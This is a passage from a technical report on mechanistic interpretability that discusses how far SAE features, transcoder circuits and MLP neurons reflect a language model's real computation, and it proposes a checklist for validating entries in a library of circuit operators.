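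The best evidence of transfer comes from vectors for naming the first or last node of a path. The researchers extracted them from short exercises and injected them into Phi-4 while it was solving a travelling salesperson problem, just after it had mentioned a route. Each vector made the model mention the corresponding city in the route more often, with no significant effect on mentions of the city at the other end. General disruption would probably not produce such a selective result.

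They also transferred vectors from AIME, a mathematics competition. Vectors labelled "spatial reasoning" and "plan final answer" made Phi-4 produce more routes and follow the nearest-city rule more often. This is weaker evidence for reuse, because the label "plan final answer" does not suggest that the vector would produce more routes. The vector may have made the model reason more thoroughly.

A primitive vector is also not a complete operator, because it can prompt the model to calculate a distance while the heads and MLPs that do the calculation remain unknown. It would fit best in a library as a tested way to trigger an operator whose components are listed in a separate entry.

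### The same operator in another model

Some operators recur across models, as successor heads do in several families. Merullo and colleagues found all the roles of the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, but its negative mover head attends only to the repeated name, while those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. A library could use the same entry for both models, but the entry would have to list each model's heads and conditions separately.

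Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the analyses were consistent over time and across sizes. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the heads behind four tasks in three models of about 1 billion parameters, trained by different developers, by selecting heads by their attention patterns and then ablating them. This method could be applied to every model, but it did not identify the same circuit in each.

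These results are compatible if models learn similar steps but implement them in different places. They also suggest that further training could make an entry out of date. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with public training checkpoints, Li and Subramani found that reuse within tasks was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined.

#### Why the parts cannot simply be moved

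Copying a head's weights into another model will usually fail, because the head reads and writes particular directions in the residual stream. A direction might mean "the previous token was Web" in one model, where a later head might read it, but mean something else or nothing at all in another.

Suppose that the second model represents the same information in rotated form, so that a vector $x$ in the first model corresponds to $x'=Rx$ in the second. The head's maps would then have to change to

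$$\text{OV}'=R\,W_OW_V\,R^{-1},\qquad \text{QK}'=R^{-\top}\,W_Q^\top W_K\,R^{-1}$$

Multiplying by $R^{-1}$ converts the second model's vectors into ones the head can use, and multiplying by $R$ converts the head's output back. This would work perfectly if the two models differed only by a rotation. Real models also differ in which features they have learned and in the size of the residual stream, which has three times as many dimensions in Gemma 2 2B as in GPT-2 small. At best, $R$ would be an approximate translation learned from data.

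Normalisation adds another difficulty. Before a head reads the stream, many recent models rescale each number $x_i$ by the typical size of all $d$ numbers in the vector:

$$\text{norm}(x)_i=\frac{\gamma_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}}$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The strength of a feature in the head's input therefore depends on everything else in the residual stream.

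For example, suppose a head scores a pair of features by multiplying their strengths, and both strengths are 4. If the typical size of the stream is 2, normalisation reduces each strength to 2, and the score is 4. If the typical size is 10, each strength becomes 0.4, and the score is 0.16. Against one other token with a score of 0, the attention weight falls from 0.98 to 0.54, even though the head's weights and the features are the same in both cases.

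An operator also depends on other parts of the model. An induction head needs an earlier head to supply its input, and its output matters only if later layers use it. Preliminary work that Anthropic shared in May 2026 suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. Merullo and colleagues' repair worked because GPT-2 Medium already had mover heads that could respond to the inhibition signal.

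The procedure for finding and testing an operator can transfer between models. The weights test for successor heads needs no SAE and only a small change for each architecture. An entry could store such a test with a separate list of components for each model that passes it. Feature numbers are useful only within one model and one SAE, so the builder would have to find the matching features again for each new model or SAE.

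## Whether the extracted units reflect the model's computation

A library entry can be easy to read, predict the model's output and change that output under intervention, yet describe a step that the model never takes. A very small function is enough to show this. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both of these circuits compute it:

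$$\text{A: }\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \text{B: }\ \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

Circuit A has one unit for "$a$ without $b$" and another for "$b$ without $a$", and adds their outputs. Circuit B counts how many inputs are on, then subtracts 2 if both are on.

| $a$, $b$ | Units in A | Output of A | Units in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
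| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model uses circuit B and an analyst describes it with circuit A. The description includes a unit for "$a$ without $b$", but nothing in the model detects this condition, because circuit B treats the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically. The description still has no reconstruction error and a faithfulness of 1 on the four ordinary inputs. The unit also has a clear meaning, and the output is 1 whenever it is active. As the description implies, changing $a$ from 1 to 0 while $b$ is 0 turns the unit off and changes the output to 0.

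Testing an unusual input such as (0.5, 0.5), where the circuits give different outputs, would expose the mistake. So would an intervention inside the model. When both inputs are on, removing circuit B's second unit raises the output from 0 to 2, and no part of circuit A could explain this. In a language model, though, the analyst doesn't know in advance where to intervene and has to start from the units that an SAE or transcoder produces. These tools are trained to be accurate and sparse, and they can be both without following the model's own steps.

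### Features from untrained models

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so whatever an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such models as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text and 32 active features per token.

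They compared each trained model with three untrained versions. One had all its weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, another kept the trained embeddings but randomized the other weights, and the third used Pythia's published weights from before training. In a stricter control, they gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

A language model scored 100 features from each SAE by describing each feature, then using the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate it. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and untrained models overlapped, while the stricter control scored near chance. Several other common measures, including variance explained, were also much closer between the trained and untrained models than between either and the control.

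Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ lists how active each one is, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z+W\varepsilon$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same activations. If each word has its own direction at the input, an SAE can still find a feature for that word after a random layer. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs sparser, but they left open which effect matters more.

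The best reply is that the scores don't capture a real difference between trained and untrained models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as abstract features should, while features in untrained models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model. The gap in scores was also wider in the smallest models, where untrained versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap for a one-layer transformer. These gaps are mildly reassuring for a pipeline that starts with a small model.

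The untrained-model control casts more doubt on a catalogue of features than on a catalogue of operators, as long as the evidence for each operator includes what the heads do and not only a readable label. A sparse autoencoder could find a feature for the word "Monday" in an untrained model, but there is no reason to expect an untrained head to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday".

### Features that change with the random seed

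An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. If SAEs recover the model's own features, then SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs from different seeds, each with about 32,000 features, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

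An algorithm then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent did.

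Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Shared features were easier to explain on average, but some unshared ones had good explanations too. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. A readable description therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the feature.

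SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones, and larger dictionaries agreed less. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90 per cent agreement with smaller ReLU dictionaries. This is good news for anyone using Bloom's SAEs, which also use a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope suite had started from the same seed. Features from neighbouring Gemma Scope layers may therefore look more alike than independently trained ones would, and a builder who merges near-copies across layers should allow for this.

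The most useful reply comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

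The average was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in either nearly every SAE or almost none. The two studies used different models, sites and dictionary sizes, so the 0.75 and 42 per cent figures don't contradict each other.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed groups of features from the reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Unstable features are active less often, so to compensate they removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still worsened predictions much more. Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, punctuation and fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

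However, the unstable features weren't simply noise, because together they covered much the same part of the activation space from one SAE to the next, although the SAEs divided it up differently. For example, one SAE might cover a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300. Both can rebuild any point in the plane, but the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so no feature counts as shared. For such features, a library should record the whole subspace instead of one arbitrary direction in it.

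Good reconstruction can't replace this check. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens and 29 per cent at 50 million. Their proof that the features converge with enough data assumes, among other conditions, that there is a single best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data can't determine which one an SAE learns.

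### Many circuits for one behaviour

The XOR example was built to have two circuits, but trained networks can contain many more. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to try every possible circuit. They found 85 "perfect" circuits, meaning circuits that still gave the right answer on all the test inputs after they removed the rest of the network.

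They then looked for logic gates that could describe the neurons in each circuit. They divided each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. The first unit in circuit B, for example, has the values 0, 1 and 2. Putting the boundary between 0 and 1 makes the unit "$a$ or $b$", while putting it between 1 and 2 makes it "$a$ and $b$". Later neurons have to fit the choice, which rules out some descriptions, but the perfect circuits still had an average of about 536 valid descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

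Causal tests didn't identify a single algorithm either. Méloux and colleagues searched a network for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate values of two different XOR algorithms. They replaced those neurons' activations with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches in total, including some for each algorithm. An analyst who started with either algorithm could therefore have found a match that passed every intervention test and stopped without testing the other.

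The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to about 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

There are fewer real alternatives than these numbers suggest, because two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately. Simple logic tasks also leave a network with a lot of spare capacity. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform far more tasks with its components. It may therefore have fewer valid explanations for each behaviour, though nobody can count them in a network that large. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale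 needs to show why. They also found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

An explanation of a single behaviour may not need to be unique, because an engineer can use any explanation that predicts what the model will do and makes it possible to control it. This argument is less convincing for a library, where an entry also implies that the same parts will do the same step in other tasks. Two explanations that agree on XOR can give different predictions about everything else those neurons do. Testing an operator on several tasks is therefore one of the few practical ways to rule out false explanations.

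### Transcoders that skip or invent steps

Unlike an SAE, which only reconstructs activations, a transcoder replaces part of the model's computation, and it can produce the same outputs through different steps. Cross-layer transcoders have an additional way to do this, because an early feature can write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the result of a one-week research sprint, shows this mismatch in a model whose steps are known.

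The researchers set the weights of a two-layer model by hand to compute "$a$ XOR $b$, and $c$ XOR $d$". Each input is +1 or −1. The first layer finds out which pairs differ, and the second layer checks that both do:

$$\begin{aligned}
e&=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f&=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\
g&=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h&=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),\\
i&=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)
\end{aligned}$$

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs perfectly rebuilt the output of both layers using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each detected one of the four input combinations with a true answer, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final one. The transcoder thus replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. In the real model, the second layer depends on the first layer's results, and the model fails when the link between them is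 cut. A separate transcoder for each layer found the second step correctly.

The sparsity penalty explains why the cross-layer version prefers the shortcut. It charges for each active feature in proportion to the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together:

$$\text{cost}\propto f\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i}\lVert d^{(i)}\rVert_2^2}$$

where $f$ is the feature's activation and $d^{(i)}$ is what it writes to layer $i$. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers costs 3 units per unit of activation, while nine separate features would cost 9. Once an early feature is active, letting it do a later layer's work is cheap.

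Two measurements suggest that this also happens in language models. On GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth.

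The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and looked like plain memorisation. A library built from the cross-layer graph would lack an operator that appears to work on other text too.

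The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer account could be the wrong one, since nobody knows the true circuit for the licence. They also didn't study attention. A reader of the original post objected that the example might show only that one transcoder missed one feature, and the abstract on the ICML site still describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary. The obvious remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

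Per-layer transcoders can have the same problem. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, uses a one-layer model that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the right features, one for positive values and one for negative values at each position. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data copies of one list, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder developed a feature for that list, although the model processes it like any other.

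Sparsity is again the cause, since one special feature is cheaper than three general ones. The difference becomes visible when the input changes slightly. Suppose the special feature adds $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$ to the output. At $x=p$ this gives exactly $p$, the correct answer. Raising the first number by 0.1 should raise only the first output by 0.1, but the special feature raises the first three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between how the model and the transcoder respond to small changes:

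$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of each output's slope with respect to each input. Training to match these slopes removed the special feature in the toy model. Olah doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in a language model, because some of the slopes probably come from unrelated features that share neurons. Without retraining, a builder can still compare a transcoder's slopes with its MLP's on the prompts behind an entry and treat a large difference as a warning.

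### How interventions can mislead

An intervention tests a unit inside the real model, so it is better evidence than a readable label. The result can still lead researchers to accept a unit the model doesn't use or reject one it does.

#### Activating an unused pathway

Patching along one direction can make the model do something it never does on ordinary text. Suppose two directions in the residual stream, $u$ and $w$, are at right angles. The value along $u$ is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, but no later component reads it. Later layers do read the value along $w$ and would use it to choose the verb. On ordinary text, however, that value is always 0, and the model gets the subject's number by another route. Patching along $u + w$ from a plural sentence into a singular one changes the value along $w$ from 0 to −1, which can change the verb through a pathway the model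 doesn't normally use.

A researcher who doesn't know this patches along $v=(u+w)/\sqrt2$, moving the plural value into the singular run. With the values along $u$ and $w$ written as a pair, the result is

$$x_{\text{patched}}=x_{\text{sing}}+v\,v^\top(x_{\text{plur}}-x_{\text{sing}})=(1,0)+(-1,-1)=(0,-1)$$

The value along $w$ is now −1, so the later layers predict the plural verb. This effect comes from a pathway that is normally inactive, although $v$ seems to carry the subject's number and separates singular from plural subjects on unpatched text.

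Copying the values along both $u$ and $w$ from the plural run reveals the error, because it gives $(-1,0)$, which leaves the verb unchanged. If patching a small subspace has an effect and patching a larger one that contains it does not, the small patch has probably produced an activation that doesn't normally occur in the model. A builder can also check whether the patched values occur when the model runs on ordinary text.

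Makelov and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and called the effect an interpretability illusion. Méloux and colleagues summarise one reply, in which Wu and colleagues argue that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model. That may be enough to steer the model, but an auditor who wants to know why it gave a particular answer needs to identify the pathway that was active at the time.

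#### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because other components compensate for its absence, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose that one head normally adds 2 to the right answer's score and a second adds 0.5, but the second adds 2 when the first has not already raised the score. Ablating the first head then lowers the score by only 0.5, a quarter of what that head normally contributes.

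Holding the other components at their original values during the ablation isolates the head's direct effect. Kamath and colleagues similarly held attention patterns fixed. A library should record both the direct effect, which shows what the head normally does, and the total effect, which shows what happens if someone removes it.

Some compensation occurs without a backup head. When removing a large component shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up the remaining contributions. If the stream's typical size falls from 10 to 8, for example, those contributions grow by 25 per cent.

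Redundancy can also come from the tool. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, a 2026 study of cross-layer transcoders, found that removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features per circuit search in Gemma 2 2B had any effect, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The study attributes this to redundancy among the transcoder's features. A null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence against an entry, and a builder should repeat the test on the whole group of features or heads that might do the same job.

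### Evidence that some units are real

The best evidence for an operator is an intervention with a specific result that the researchers could predict. A wrong answer after an ablation is weaker evidence, because many changes to a model will damage its answer. Gould and colleagues replaced one digit feature in "fifth" and got "eighth", and Deng and colleagues got the official language of Nigeria from a question about China's currency. A meaningless direction would rarely produce the exact answer predicted from the operator's description.

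Predictions about intermediate steps are an even stronger test. In Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task, for example, a rival explanation has to account for the change in the later heads as well as the new answer. In the XOR example, such a test distinguishes circuits A and B even though they produce the same outputs.

#### Comparison with supervised features

On a task that researchers already understand, they can compare SAE features with features built from the right labels. In the indirect-object task, the labels include which name is repeated and which name comes first. A simple way to build a supervised feature for a label $\ell$, such as "the repeated name is John", is to average the activations over all the prompts with that label and subtract the overall average:

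$$u_\ell=\mathbb{E}[x\mid \ell]-\mathbb{E}[x]$$

The researcher changes the repeated name from John to Mary by subtracting John's supervised feature vector and adding Mary's, then tries to make the same change with a few SAE features. The supervised features show how much control is possible at that point in the model, so if the SAE features fail where the supervised ones succeed, the SAE has missed something the model uses.

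Makelov (2024) found that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features matched supervised features for steering a model on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. This is encouraging because the SAE is trained without labels. However, the result covers only one task, and steering might succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The comparison also requires knowing the relevant labels in advance, so it can check the method but not the new operators the method finds elsewhere.

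#### A test on a known mechanism

Another check is whether a method recovers a known mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies this check to cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small's greater-than task, starting from the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

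Goodfire's researchers trained a transcoder with 49,152 features per layer on 100 million tokens. With all the MLPs replaced, the model matched the original's top prediction 59 per cent of the time. They traced the graph for the 1711 sentence and took the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten likeliest answers. They then measured how much each feature would raise or lower every possible year $y$:

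$$\text{attr}(f,y)=\Big(\sum_{i\ge \ell} a_f\,d_f^{(i)}\Big)\cdot w_y$$

Here $a_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ in layer $\ell$, $d_f^{(i)}$ is what the feature writes to layer $i$, and $w_y$ is the direction that raises the score of year $y$. Repeating this for about 100 starting years gave an input-output map for each feature, like those Hanna, Liu and Variengien had made for neurons.

The graph had the right overall shape, with a dense set of features running from the token "11" to the end of the sentence. Its most influential features raised the scores of large numbers, and some were active just before larger numbers in prices and percentages as well as dates. These findings came from a single prompt, without the laborious experiments behind the original result.

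It recovered the comparison itself less well. A greater-than operator must depend on the starting year, but the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" favoured roughly the same years whatever the start, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Other features worked only for a narrow range of starting years, one for 6 to 14 and another for 11 alone, which makes them look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule. Another feature, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

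The method also found some features that the earlier work had not. One raises the probability of even years after an odd starting year, and in ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a pair such as "pros and cons". The researchers suggest that it represents opposition in general, which would make it an interesting operator, but they report no intervention to test this. They also picked the clearest features by hand, so these examples don't show how often the method succeeds.

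A builder who knew only the transcoder's results could reasonably have written an entry called "prefer large numbers", with many exceptions. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference may come from choosing features on one prompt. Averaging over several starting years might have removed the distractions. Cross-layer transcoders may also have produced narrow features because they favour lookup tables, but the experiment doesn't test this. Dunefsky and colleagues had found features for ranges of starting years with ordinary transcoders, so a sensible next step would be to run both kinds of transcoder on the same prompts.

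### A test list for library entries

Each of these problems needs a different check. The checks listed below are for a single entry whose faithfulness the builder has already measured in the usual way.

| Test | What to do | What counts against the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Random-model control | Repeat the extraction on a copy of the model with random weights, and score the result in the same way | The copy yields an equally good entry |
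| Second seed | Train another SAE or transcoder with a different seed, and look for the same features or the same subspace | Neither reappears, or the operator's effect disappears with the new features |
| Held-out prompts | Test the condition on new wording, new tasks and values outside the original range, including cases where the operator should not apply | The operator is absent where it should apply, or active where it shouldn't |
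| Predicted interventions | Write down the expected answer and the expected change in an intermediate step before running the test, then compare with random directions of the same size | The answer merely gets worse, or random directions do as well |
| Rival explanation | State another circuit or rule that fits the same evidence, and find an input or intervention on which the two disagree | The rival predicts the result better, or no available test can separate them |

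The random-model control takes about as much compute as the original extraction, but one run can serve the whole library. All entries can also share a single run with a second seed. The other tests have to be designed for each entry, and finding a good rival takes the most thought.

A natural alternative explanation for the successor head in Pythia-1.4B is that it favours larger items in the same series. This fits the failed edits to a lower digit but not the successful edits, which favoured one particular item. The entry should therefore include both a next-item step and a general preference for larger items.

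## Other ways to choose the units

Several of the problems with SAEs and transcoders arise because each is a second network trained to imitate part of the original model. Whole attention heads avoid this but are often polysemantic. Researchers have therefore tried other units, including the MLP's own neurons and small pieces of the weight matrices. A team at OpenAI also trained new models with so few connections that a person can follow them.

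### MLP neurons

Neurons are the cheapest unit, because the model already contains them. In most recent models, neuron $i$ of an MLP reads the residual stream $x$ along two directions, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and writes along one, $w_i$:

$$a_i(x)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top x)\,(u_i^\top x),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays close to zero for negative inputs, so $g_i$ acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation $a_i$ can be positive or negative, so the neuron writes in the direction of $w_i$ or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these two signs the neuron's poles. GPT-2 small uses an older kind of neuron that has no gate and reads from only one direction.

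The sum over neurons is exact, so using neurons as units introduces no reconstruction error. Researchers moved away from neurons partly because SAE features seemed to give much smaller circuits, as in Marks and colleagues' test of subject-verb agreement.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that earlier comparisons should have used the activations $a_i$ instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output. One active neuron adds the vector $w_i$, which can change every coordinate of the output, so preserving one neuron's effect might require keeping thousands of coordinates. The researchers repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 to test it. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

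SAE features still had a small lead, which disappeared when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP. RelP treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant taken from the current run. For example, SiLU turns 2 into about 1.76, so RelP multiplies by 0.88 and ignores how this factor would change with the input. RelP also splits the credit equally between the gate and the value the gate multiplies. The contributions then add up from layer to layer, and RelP needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten.

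With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the unmodified model. The SAE circuits could include the SAEs' reconstruction error as a node, so the comparison didn't put the SAEs at a disadvantage by leaving that error out.

The connections were much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent, which is far too many to read. The circuits also contain no attention heads. All the heads keep running while neurons outside the circuit are set to their averages, so the test doesn't show which heads the behaviour depends on.

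#### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model, using cross-layer transcoders.

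To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states in general, and the new answers fitted the labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron from layer 23 on 50 such questions. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, so the neuron is a good candidate for part of a "state to capital" operator. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and the other 234 remain unexplained. They also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand.

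### The claim that most neurons have one main job

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood without an SAE. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and bases his argument partly on a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

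Cammarata thinks neurons that seem to do unrelated things started with one function that broadened during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron seemed to respond to "pr", Base64 strings and Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

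Cammarata also thinks that a famous neuron in an image model, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These extra cases matter because the V-shape explanation predicts what else will activate the neuron, which is harder than finding something that cats and cars have in common.

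#### Objections to the definition and the numbers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

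Counting poles separately also makes the result look cleaner, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. This wouldn't be a problem in a library that records the sign as part of the condition.

Many readers compared the 90 per cent with Cammarata's 2023 work at OpenAI, which could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi that the two figures don't measure the same thing. The earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since looked at GPT-2 XL again and thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. This figure is more relevant to anyone working on GPT-2 small, which belongs to the same family.

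Nanda also worries that someone who understands part of what a neuron does may still miss the rest. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it activates together with a neuron for socks. Operators often depend on such combinations, so a library of well-labelled neurons could still lack most of the model's operators.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, treats polysemantic neurons as widespread and uses several cooperating language-model agents to describe the different concepts that one neuron responds to.

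#### Testing the descriptions

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put the claim in a form that others can test. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though the researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

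AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but this is an easy test for most neurons. After a neuron was ablated, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a simulation could at best repair.

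In a third test, the agents wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to, because a description that only happened to fit the examples would be unlikely to lead to such text.

#### How many neurons a token needs

Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. That is a smaller increase than a single late-layer SAE would cause in GPT-2 small, but it may not be negligible. With the illustrative constants used earlier for GPT-2 small ($b=0.05$ and no floor), a 2.9 per cent rise would be equivalent to training the model with about 56 per cent of the compute.

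The result might also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. It is a pseudonymous group's first post on the forum LessWrong and is not peer-reviewed, but the measurement is simple enough for others to repeat.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
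| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

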